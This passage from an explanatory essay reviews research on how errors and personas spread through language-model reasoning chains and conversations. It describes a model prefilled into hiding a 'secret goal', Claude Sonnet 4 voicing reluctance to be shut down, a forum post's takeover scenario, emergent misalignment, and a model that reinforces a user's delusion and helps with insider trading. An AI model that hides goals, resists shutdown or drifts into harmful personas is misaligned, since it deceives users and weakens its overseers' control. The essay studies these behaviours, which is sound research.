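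A model that expects more errors after seeing one can be predicting correctly. Suppose that 99 out of 100 people who write out running totals never make a mistake, and the other gets half of their lines wrong. A perfect predictor of their text initially gives each line a 0.5% chance of being wrong. After one mistake, it gives the next line a 50% chance, because only the careless writer makes any. This is wrong only if the aim is to give the correct total, since an earlier mistake doesn't change what 57 plus 46 is.

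This inference alone doesn't make errors more frequent as the text gets longer. If the predictor samples from its own probabilities, 1% of its texts have mistakes on about half of their lines and the rest have none, so about 0.5% of lines are wrong at every position.

The error rate rises if the model also makes mistakes that the writers would not have made. Suppose limited computation causes it to add wrongly on 1% of lines. It then treats its slip as evidence that the careless writer wrote the text, and gets half of the following lines wrong. By line 100, it has probably slipped at least once, and line 100 has about a 32% chance of being wrong. The same thing happened when greedy decoding forced a model into a loop.

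Sinha and colleagues suggest a similar explanation. Models learn from examples in a prompt by inferring what would probably come next, and the same ability may lead them to continue a series of mistakes. This would explain why larger models, which are better at predicting text, are no less affected. The experiments don't show what the models infer, so this remains a hypothesis.

### Thinking before each reply

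Qwen3 models also have a thinking mode, in which they write a reasoning chain before each reply. In this mode, accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same regardless of what share of the earlier totals in the history were wrong, even when all of them were.

Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reward training may have made the models aim to succeed at the task instead of producing the most likely continuation. The software also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, which may lead the models to think about each new turn independently. In the chains that Sinha and colleagues read, the models did not refer back to their earlier answers.

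Their experiments don't show which reason matters more. Finding out would require testing a reward-trained model that keeps its earlier reasoning in context. The closest test used Gemma3 models told to reason step by step, with computer-generated reasoning for all earlier turns left in the history. Errors in the history still lowered their accuracy, so writing out reasoning doesn't prevent the problem by itself. But these models weren't trained for a thinking mode as Qwen3 was, and their earlier reasoning wasn't deleted, so either could explain why their results differed from Qwen3's.

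For a single reasoning chain, it matters which explanation is right. Reward training could protect a chain against errors in its own earlier steps, but deleting reasoning between turns could not, because those steps stay in context while the model writes the next one.

Sinha and colleagues tried several other remedies:

- *Self-verification.* They told the model to check its previous total and recalculate the whole sum if necessary. This helped Gemma3 models in the early turns, but the checks used up the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can read at once, and accuracy then collapsed. The thinking Qwen3 models gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic errors in the check itself.
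- *A shorter context.* They let the model see only its most recent turns. The fewer turns it saw, the longer it kept the total correctly. This works because the task requires only the last total and the next word.
- *Voting.* A majority vote over several replies per turn helped only slightly. All the samples read the same history, so any error that the history makes likely can win the vote.

### Errors that persist without spreading

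Some parts of a task fail more easily than others. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, a ledger of 400 records, one per message. The model had to number each record, process its contents (for example, by adding two numbers), and recognise codes that had appeared up to 300 records earlier. The model's replies, including its mistakes, stayed in the context, and Serval scored the three parts separately.

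Over 20 runs, the counter was correct at all 8,000 steps. Processing errors stayed between about 0.4% and 0.5% per step. The model clearly got worse only at recognizing duplicates, where the chance of a first error rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. One reason is that long gaps between repeats can only occur late in the ledger. But false alarms, in which the model reported a new code as already seen, also increased, from 1 in the first half to 39 in the second, although both halves had similar numbers of new codes.

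Earlier mistakes can't fully explain the increase in duplicate errors. When Serval counted only the steps before a run's first mistake of any kind, the rate of duplicate errors still rose from 3 in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385. Serval acknowledges that eight errors are weak evidence.

In a follow-up experiment, Serval added 10 to the counter in one of the model's own replies, about 100 records into each run. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number. When every later message included a reminder of the correct count, the model returned to it within two steps in all 20 runs.

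The uncorrected runs would contain no new mistakes by Sinha and colleagues' measure, because each number was one more than the last. So an error can persist without making further errors more likely. A persistent error may be just as harmful in a reasoning chain, since one wrong intermediate result is enough to make the final answer wrong.

Repeated corrections were much more reliable than a single one. In Serval's test, irrelevant text before every message made the counter fail in 15 of 20 runs within 200 steps. When a reminder was also added before every message, the counter never failed. With only one reminder, just after the first error, 8 of the 15 runs that could be analysed returned to the correct count for at least five steps, and 4 of those later went wrong again. The reminders came from a program with access to the correct count, which a deployed system may not have. The results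 come from one small model and one artificial task.

### False steps inside a chain

These experiments all concern conversations, where the model has already given each reply and the user has moved on. Inside a reasoning chain, the model can return to an earlier step before it answers. To test whether it does, researchers insert a false step and let the model continue.

One such study, *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026), tested nine open reasoning models on 600 competition mathematics problems that all nine had solved. The researchers cut each model's own chain at five points, from 10% to 90% of its length. At each point, they inserted a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, a paragraph from Wikipedia, or the start of a chain on an unrelated topic, among other changes. They then sampled eight continuations of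 each altered chain.

Most models recovered on nearly all problems, where recovery means that at least five of the eight continuations reached the correct answer. Early changes did more harm than late ones, and the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, recovered least well. The two strongest models stayed above 99% accuracy even after five wrong steps with some reasoning in between. Results on science and logic questions were similar.

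Models need extra reasoning to recover. A wrong step made the chain of thought 9% to 32% longer in eight of the nine models, and the Wikipedia paragraph made it at least 53% longer in all nine.

Expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check", seem to play a large part in recovery. In undisturbed chains, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt about the preceding reasoning. The share rose sharply after most insertions and returned to normal within about five sentences. When another model paraphrased the chain up to the cut, keeping its content but removing much of its hesitation, only about 8% of the sentences that followed expressed doubt. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change, including inserting false statements. In Yoon and colleagues' experiments, calibration also depended on such phrases.

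Another result suggests that a model doesn't always continue at the level of whoever wrote the text so far. When QwQ-32B continued altered chains that the 1.5-billion-parameter model had begun, it recovered on 97.1% of problems, compared with 99.3% for its own altered chains. The small model recovered on 67.1% with QwQ-32B's chains and 65.3% with its own. Success therefore depended almost entirely on which model finished the chain. However, all the original chains had led to correct answers, so the small model's chains may have contained few signs that a weaker model wrote them.

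Models do much worse when the chain starts on the wrong problem. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, by placing a ready-made passage at the start of the chain (*How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*). Some passages solved an unrelated question, some solved a slightly altered version of the question, and some solved the right question incorrectly. In the worst case, the model lost 92% of its original accuracy.

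When asked directly, the larger models almost always identified an unrelated passage as being about a different question. But when the same passage appeared as the start of their own reasoning, they tended to continue it. The first tenth of the passage was enough to cause this. With these short passages, the smallest model was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest.

Yang and colleagues read 30 cases in which the largest model failed when given a short unrelated passage. In 28 of them, the model continued the unrelated line of thought. It stopped to re-examine its reasoning at least once in 29 of the 30, but only checked details within the wrong problem. An instruction to look for mistakes made almost no difference. Adding "But wait, let me think again" to the passage raised accuracy by 15 to 34 percentage points when the passage was an incorrect solution or a complete solution to an altered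 question, but accuracy was still at most about half its normal level.

Copying may explain some of this failure. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports that open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters tend to repeat an answer stated in the chain instead of deriving it again from the reasoning. Yang and colleagues' complete passages usually included a final answer that the model could copy. The short unrelated passages generally ended long before reaching an answer, so copying is unlikely to explain the failures with those passages.

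The two studies of recovery used some of the same models, so their results probably differ because of what the researchers inserted. Von Recum and colleagues inserted a false step into a chain that already contained correct steps on the right problem, and the false step conflicted with them. Yang and colleagues inserted a passage that nothing else in the chain contradicted, so the model would have had to look back at the question to notice the mistake. This fits the earlier point that a model can catch a wrong calculation more easily than a wrong framing.

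von Recum and colleagues object that a foreign passage at the start of a chain is more like an attack than an ordinary mistake. Neither study measures how often models would write such errors themselves.

### Early assumptions in conversation

Models sometimes start on the wrong problem even when no researcher has caused them to, especially when the user hasn't yet said everything that matters. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 instructions for tasks such as programming, database queries and school mathematics into separate details. A simulated user then revealed at most one detail per message. In one example, the user starts by asking how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, and only later says how many snowballs he needs and how fast he makes them.

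Across 15 models, scores were 39% lower on average when the model received the instruction in parts rather than all at once. Scores in the best runs fell by only 16%, but the gap between the best and worst runs on the same instruction more than doubled, so the outcome depended heavily on chance. Even at temperature 0, a gap of about 30 points remained.

Laban and colleagues found that models often proposed a complete solution too early, filled in missing details with assumptions, and then relied on those assumptions even after the user had supplied the actual details. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others. Their replies were about a third longer, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions. Deleting a model's reasoning between turns doesn't remove assumptions that the model also wrote in its reply.

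With two models, Laban and colleagues tested whether it helps to repeat what the user has said:

| Average score on four tasks | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction in one message | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| List of all details in one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One detail per message | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One detail per message, with all earlier details repeated each time | 65.3 | 61.8 |
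| One detail per message, then a final message with all details | 76.6 | 66.5 |

GPT-4o scored 14 points lower when a message with all the details came at the end of a conversation than when it got the same details in a single message, and GPT-4o-mini scored 18 points lower. Since the information was the same, the earlier conversation, which included the model's premature answers, must account for most of the difference, though the conversation's length may also have contributed.

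The mistake resembles the self-delusion in the ladder example, and the model could avoid it by resampling its guess whenever the user adds a detail. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the mistake comes from a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean, not from a lack of capability. Both explanations could be true, since a model may misread the user at first and then keep relying on that misreading.

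### Removing the model's own replies

If a model's earlier replies harm its later ones, removing them should help. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, using conversations in Laban and colleagues' format and five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. They kept the user's messages, replaced each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final reply again.

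Replacing the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged" raised the average score by only 2.7 points on a 100-point scale over 2,973 conversations. In a smaller sample of 264, the gain was 6.9 points. Repeating "Acknowledged" until each replacement was as long as the original reply gave almost the same gain, 6.8 points, so the improvement in that sample came from removing the content of the replies, not from shortening the context.

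The effect varied widely between conversations. Li and colleagues selected 237 conversations in which the model had done clearly worse than it did with the full instruction. They replaced one reply at a time and let the model continue from there. In 64% of these conversations, at least one replacement improved the final score, although most replacements changed nothing.

A program that prunes the context would probably achieve less than Li and colleagues did. They chose conversations that had gone badly, and some might have gone better on any second attempt. They also tried about six replacements per conversation and counted a success if any of them helped, whereas a program would have to decide which reply to remove before seeing the result.

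Pruning a reasoning chain also risks removing results that later steps need. Summarising the chain would keep those results, but if the summary left out the model's doubts, the model might question its reasoning less and make more mistakes, as models did after von Recum and colleagues' paraphrases.

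## How a chain can settle on a spurious framing or character

A chain can go wrong without containing a single false step, if it begins to read like the work of a particular kind of author and the model continues it in that author's manner. Pretraining text comes from engineers, novelists, conspiracy theorists and many others, and the best prediction of the next word depends on who is writing. One can therefore describe a model of such text as a mixture of possible authors. Each author a has a weight w(a), which is the probability that a is writing, given the text so far. The probability of the next step z is the weighted average

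Q(z) = the sum over all authors a of w(a) × P(z | a).

Once the model has written z, Bayes' rule gives each author a new weight:

new w(a) = w(a) × P(z | a) / Q(z).

Step z therefore multiplies the odds of author a over author b by P(z | a) / P(z | b), the *likelihood ratio* of the step. The same formulas apply to framings, which is how the remark about the apology tripled the odds on manners in the ladder example.

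### Why a chain commits to one author

Suppose a text has two possible authors, Ann and Ben, who are equally likely at the start. Each step has two possible wordings. Ann picks the first 60% of the time and Ben picks it 40% of the time, so each step multiplies the odds by 1.5 in favour of one of them. Sampling step by step from this mixture produces the same texts, equally often, as tossing a coin once to choose the author and letting that author write everything. After 100 steps, a typical text has about 60 steps in one author's preferred wording and 40 in the other's, which puts the odds at 1.5 to the power 20, or about 3,300 to 1, in favour of the author whose wording is more frequent. The odds favour Ann in roughly half the texts and Ben in the other half, and few texts remain in doubt.

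A chain settles on one author whenever the possible authors write differently. In text by Ann, the average log-likelihood ratio in her favour is the KL divergence between her choices and Ben's, which is positive when their choices differ. The more they differ, the sooner the chain settles.

Commitment doesn't make a rare character common, however. If the model samples faithfully from the mixture, a character's weight is a martingale, and this limits how often the weight can ever become large. Suppose someone follows many chains, records the character's weight after each step, and freezes the record of any chain in which the weight reaches c. Freezing a record doesn't change its expected value, so the average record stays at the starting weight, w0. Every frozen record is at least c, and no record is below zero. Therefore

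c × (the share of chains that ever reach c) ≤ w0,

and the share is at most w0 / c. Probability theorists call this Ville's inequality. The length of the chain does not appear in it. A character that starts at 0.001 can pass one half in at most 0.2% of chains, even if they run for a million steps. About half of those chains later turn away from the character again, so only about 0.1% of chains end up committed to it, which matches its starting weight.

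The starting weight here is the one the model learned, so if training has made a character a hundred times too common, the bound is a hundred times looser.

The bound also requires the model to have sampled every step. Suppose a character with a weight of 0.001 opens half of its texts with a certain phrase, and everyone else opens one text in a thousand with it. The phrase raises the character's weight to about 0.33. A faithful sampler would write the phrase in only 0.15% of its chains, but if a person types it into the model's reasoning, every chain starts with the character's weight at 0.33.

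In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) asked Claude Opus 4 what set it apart from other AI assistants, and started its reasoning with a sentence about being careful not to reveal "my secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips", planned to keep the goal hidden, and then gave an ordinary, friendly answer. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that any part of the model's training encouraged this goal. Paperclips are a stock example in stories about AI takeover, and the model had written its reasoning in the voice of a fictional AI. The example shows that one phrase can greatly change a reasoning chain, but not how often the model would write such a phrase unprompted.

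### A small push in one direction

Ville's inequality fails if a model misjudges its own text in a consistent direction. Suppose the steps contain no real evidence about the author, so the odds should stay where they are, but the model treats each step as slightly favouring one character. The character again starts at 0.001:

| Steps | Weight if each step multiplies the odds by 1.01 | Weight if each step multiplies the odds by 1.05 |
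|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.003 | 0.116 |
| 200 | 0.007 | 0.945 |
| 500 | 0.127 | almost 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.955 | almost 1 |

With the larger push, the weight passes one half at step 142.

Errors of the same size do far less if they raise and lower the odds equally often. After 100 random errors of 5%, the odds are typically off by a factor of about 1.6 either way. Moving the odds as far as the steady push does in 142 steps would typically take about 20,000 such errors. Whether a model's errors share a direction therefore matters most.

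Real evidence in the text can also cancel a push. In a text by Ann, a typical step lowers the odds on Ben by about 8%, which outweighs a 5% push in his favour. A weak push can therefore bring in only a character who writes almost exactly like the usual author. This limit gives little protection against a character who writes like the usual author for a long time and then does something different, because the push can build up while nothing in the text counts against it.

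### What could cause a steady push

*A smart enough LLM might be deadly simply if you run it for long enough*, a speculative post on an online forum, argues that the push could come from the characters. It concedes the exact case: if an ideal model samples at its own probabilities, the expected mixture at the next step is the same as the current one. The rest of the argument concerns real models, and it runs as follows:

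- A model with limited computation learns shortcuts, and some of these make its predictions wrong in particular directions.
- When the model continues its own text, each such error becomes part of the input, so the errors accumulate.
- Some characters are slightly more goal-directed than others, or more aware that a language model is generating them. Their words may lead the model to write more characters like them.
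- Over a long enough text, this works like natural selection and ends with a single, highly capable agent in control of the output.

The post's author is not confident in this and does not know how realistic the threat is. It would require a model that can keep writing about ever more capable characters without becoming incoherent, and the author acknowledges that this may never happen. One reader replied that people will deliberately run such models as agents long before one becomes an agent by accident.

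According to the post, training wouldn't remove such a feedback loop because a model doesn't generate text in pretraining, so nothing penalises the loop directly. This is correct, but training on fixed text does limit the loop indirectly. Foster and colleagues showed that a model with a low enough log loss also produces whole texts with nearly the right frequencies, at least up to the length of its training texts. The limit is weak for rare characters. If a model ends 11.6% of its chains as a character who should appear in 0.1% of them, its log loss may rise by as little as 0.12 nats per chain. Reward training does use the model's own chains, but it discourages drift only if the drift lowers the score.

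The argument is weakest on which kind of text accumulating errors would favour. They could favour any kind, and the experiments so far point to duller ones. Low temperature drives chains into loops. If a model treats its own slips as evidence about the author, as Sinha and colleagues' results may suggest, the character that becomes more probable is a careless writer. A limited model's mistakes probably look more like those of a confused writer than a cunning one. No experiment in these sources has shown a character becoming more probable because it chose its words to that end.

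Marks and colleagues measured one case in which a character biased a model's output. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message from a user about to toss a coin. One side would lead to a task the model tends to prefer, such as a question about dice, and the other to one it tends to avoid, such as planning a mass poisoning. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue it. In one version, it wrote the side with the preferred task 88% of the time and the other side 1% of the time. The tendency held across 50 versions that varied the tasks and swapped the sides. The pretrained model that Claude Sonnet 4.5 is based on usually gave each side about 50%.

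So a character's preferences can distort the probabilities a model assigns to events that the character neither writes nor controls. But this distortion favours the model's usual character, the helpful assistant, and it comes from the training that created that character rather than building up over the course of a text.

Reward training could also favour different characters in different situations. Marks and colleagues imagine a model trained to keep users engaged. It might learn to switch between characters until it finds one the user likes, even if none of the characters wants to keep users engaged. They offer this as a possibility, without evidence that it has happened.

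### Do models select among characters?

According to the persona selection model, described by Marks and colleagues, pretraining teaches a language model to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. A strict version treats each training example as evidence about who the Assistant is. It uses the same formula as the author mixture, with training examples in place of sampled steps.

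The best support comes from experiments on *emergent misalignment*. When researchers trained models to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests, the models also began, in unrelated conversations, to express a wish to harm people. An author who slips security holes into someone's program is more likely to be malicious, so the examples raise the weight of malicious characters. If the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, the same code is little evidence of its author's character, and the broad misalignment does not appear. The likelihood ratio explains this difference, but a theory based only on the code would not.

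These experiments concern training, which permanently changes the model. They don't show whether a chain can shift the character in the same way within one answer. Marks and colleagues say it is unclear whether models treat their reasoning as the Assistant's thoughts or as a calculation that helps to produce the Assistant's reply. In one example, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned correctly that 3 + 5 = 8, then began its answer by denying it before correcting itself. In that case, at least, the answer did not simply continue in the voice of the chain.

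Marks and colleagues are also unsure how much of a model's behaviour the theory explains. The coin experiment counts against the strictest version, because a pure predictor of text should not favour one side of the coin. Trained models also contain a small share of internal features that their pretrained versions lack. Models also sometimes stop writing as any character. For example, an assistant asked to repeat one word many times may start producing text that resembles its pretraining data.

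### Evidence from conversations

The probability a model gives to a character can also rise as a text continues. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, Asvin G. (2026) had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct describe, as a noir detective, a pirate captain and a drill sergeant, what it thinks about when looking at the stars. He then fed each answer back to the model under a plain instruction to be a helpful assistant and measured its surprisal (the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each token). Over the first 20 tokens, average surprisal was two to three times as high as under the original role. By token 80, the gap was much smaller.

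The author mixture predicts this. The text is very unlikely for an assistant, so each token shifts weight to the role, and the role's next words become less surprising. G. calls this interpretation speculative. A model that merely picked up the vocabulary and rhythm of the preceding sentences would also show a drop in surprisal, without inferring anything about an author. The answers were short replies to a question, not reasoning chains, and the model read them instead of sampling them under the assistant prompt. The experiment therefore tests how a model responds to a character's text, but doesn't measure how often an assistant would start writing such text.

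In another test from the same paper, the model read one-sentence news summaries and judged whether it had written them. Acting as the plain assistant, it put the probability at 0.89 for summaries it had written as a librarian and 0.05 for those it had written as a pirate. A single sentence can thus be strong evidence about its author, unless the character resembles the assistant.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied drift over whole conversations. They had three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters answer questions in 275 roles, including consultant, jester and ghost, and averaged each model's activations (the numbers a network computes as it processes text) for each role. The Assistant Axis is the direction from the average of the roles to the activations of the model's usual character. A reply's position on this axis indicates how close the model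 is to that character. Only Qwen 3 32B had training for long reasoning, and Lu and colleagues turned off its thinking mode.

Other language models played the users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed near their usual character in conversations about programming or writing, but drifted away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI. Some of the results were harmful. In one conversation, a user's family had become worried, and Qwen told the user, "You're not losing touch with reality".

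To find out what causes the drift, Lu and colleagues tried to predict a reply's position on the axis from the user's latest message alone. The message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. They conclude that a model's position depends mainly on the latest message and much less on its previous position.

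This counts against self-reinforcing drift. If each unusual reply made the next one more unusual, the model's previous position should strongly affect its next one. But the evidence is indirect because users respond to what the model has written. A strange reply can prompt a strange question, which prompts a stranger reply. Predicting the model's position from both its previous position and the user's message would be a more direct test.

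Ordinary requests can also return a model to its usual character. Lu and colleagues told Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading, and it gave out unethical advice. After the user asked for several practical explanations, its position returned to the normal range, and in half of the runs it then refused a request about obtaining a fake passport. The forum post predicts a shift in the opposite direction.

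Models rarely answered harmfully when they were close to their usual character, but moving away from it does not by itself make a model harmful. In Qwen, the roles of angel and demon were about equally far from the usual character, yet the demon gave more harmful answers. When Lu and colleagues prevented the activations from moving too far along the axis, harmful answers to prompts that assign the model a bad character fell by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of ability. The position on the axis therefore affects what models write.

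This drift does not violate Ville's inequality, because the user's messages come from outside the model, and each can shift the weights as abruptly as the phrase about a secret goal did. A reasoning chain that receives no new input after the question has no such source of change, so any drift towards a character would have to come from the question, chance, or the model's own errors.

### Evidence from reasoning chains

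In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which models do worse when they reason for longer. They asked models, among other things, whether they would mind being switched off, for instance to make way for a better assistant. The share of answers in which Claude Sonnet 4 accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47% as it reasoned for longer. It tended to deny any wish to survive when it answered without reasoning, but with a large reasoning budget it often described a reluctance to stop, in increasingly emotional language. It also questioned whether this feeling was real.

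This reasoning chain seems to settle into the voice of a character that wishes to survive. Other models did not show the same shift. For OpenAI's o3, the share rose from 72% to 76%, and for DeepSeek R1 it stayed at about 71% to 72%. Gema and colleagues tested 15 sets of safety questions and chose to analyse this one because its trends were the clearest. Most of the others showed no clear trend. They lengthened the chains by telling the models to think harder, so the instructions differed as well as the length. The result suggests that a shift of this kind can occur in one model on one subject, but it doesn't show that beliefs drift within a chain that a model writes under one fixed prompt.

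The same paper gives stronger evidence of spurious framings. Gema and colleagues wrote trivial questions in the style of famous puzzles. One states the probability that two people in a room share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are (one). The models often began by comparing the problem to the birthday paradox, then attempted a complicated solution. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1 became less accurate when told to reason for longer. Adding irrelevant puzzles to the question tended to improve accuracy, most clearly for o3, apparently because the famous puzzle became harder to recognise.

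The wording of the question, rather than an unlucky draw, gives the wrong framing a large initial weight in the mixture formula, and the first sentence of the chain increases that weight. Ville's inequality doesn't prevent this, because it only limits characters and framings that start out rare. Averaging over more chains doesn't help either, because most chains make the same mistake.

In another task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. Study time was the best predictor, correlating at 0.73 with the real grades. Claude Opus 4 relied on it when answering without reasoning, but with more reasoning it gave more weight to sleep and stress, which sound plausible but predict grades less well. The shift went in the same direction for many students, so it is a directed drift in framing. When the prompt included examples of students with their grades, the drift largely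 disappeared.

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked more generally whether failures are directed or random. They ran each model at least 30 times on most questions and split its error into squared bias, which averaging over runs would not remove, and variance between runs. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the total error that comes from variance. It is 0 for a model that always picks the same wrong option and 1 for a model that is wrong only because its answers scatter.

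Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and safety questions. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors were, meaning that variance made up a larger share of the error. Long chains usually come from hard questions, so they also compared longer and shorter runs on the *same* question or task. The longer runs were again more incoherent, with about the same accuracy. On a question about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response in nearly every run.

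This is evidence against most chains drifting towards the same character. If every long chain drifted towards the character of an AI determined to survive, the answers would agree, and the error would be mostly bias. Hägele and colleagues therefore expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

The measure is much less informative about rare takeovers. If a share q of chains answers a yes-or-no question wrongly, and error is the squared difference between the answer and the truth, then the total error is q, the squared bias is q², and the variance is q(1 − q). The error-incoherence is therefore 1 − q. If a consistent influence brought one harmful character into 11.6% of chains, and only those chains answered wrongly, the error-incoherence would be 88%, so the errors would look mostly random even though a single character caused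 all of them.

Chains can also vary from one another while each stays coherent. Once a text has committed to Ann or Ben, it remains consistent with that author, but different runs can commit to different authors. A model that samples faithfully from a mixture of authors will therefore show more variance as its chains grow long enough to commit to one. Hägele and colleagues' results fit this account as well as they fit the idea that long chains become incoherent.

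The two studies of Claude Sonnet 4 are compatible for a similar reason. The average answer fell from 60% to 47%, while individual chains still disagreed with one another at both lengths.

### How many characters a predictor has to choose from

The author mixture describes a pretrained model better than it describes an assistant, because later training concentrates the weight on one character. Ville's inequality then sets a tighter limit on how often a chain can come to favor another character. If training reduces a harmful character's starting weight from 0.001 to 0.00001, at most 0.002% of faithfully sampled chains can ever give it a weight of one half. The models in Lu and colleagues' conversations stayed close to their usual character during ordinary work, which is consistent with this.

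However, Lu and colleagues conclude that this training "only loosely tethers" models to their usual character, since an emotional conversation was enough to move them away from it. Narrowing the range of characters also helps only if the chosen character is a good one. Emergent misalignment shows that training on a narrow set of bad examples can give a malicious character a large weight in every conversation. A chain can then start in that character without having to drift into it.

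A model that predicts facts has less need for characters in its chains. Scientist AI would keep what people write separate from what is true, and would reason in statements with sampled truth values. It would still need to model authors, because people's aims help explain what they write, but it could estimate the probability that a writer is lying without continuing the writer's text. If the design works as intended, a step in the chain would be evidence about other facts, not about who is speaking.

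Spurious framings are harder to avoid. A framing such as "This question is a version of the birthday paradox" is a claim about the world, and a predictor can overestimate its probability just as a language model can. If the predictor samples the claim as true, the later steps will follow correctly from it but answer the wrong question.
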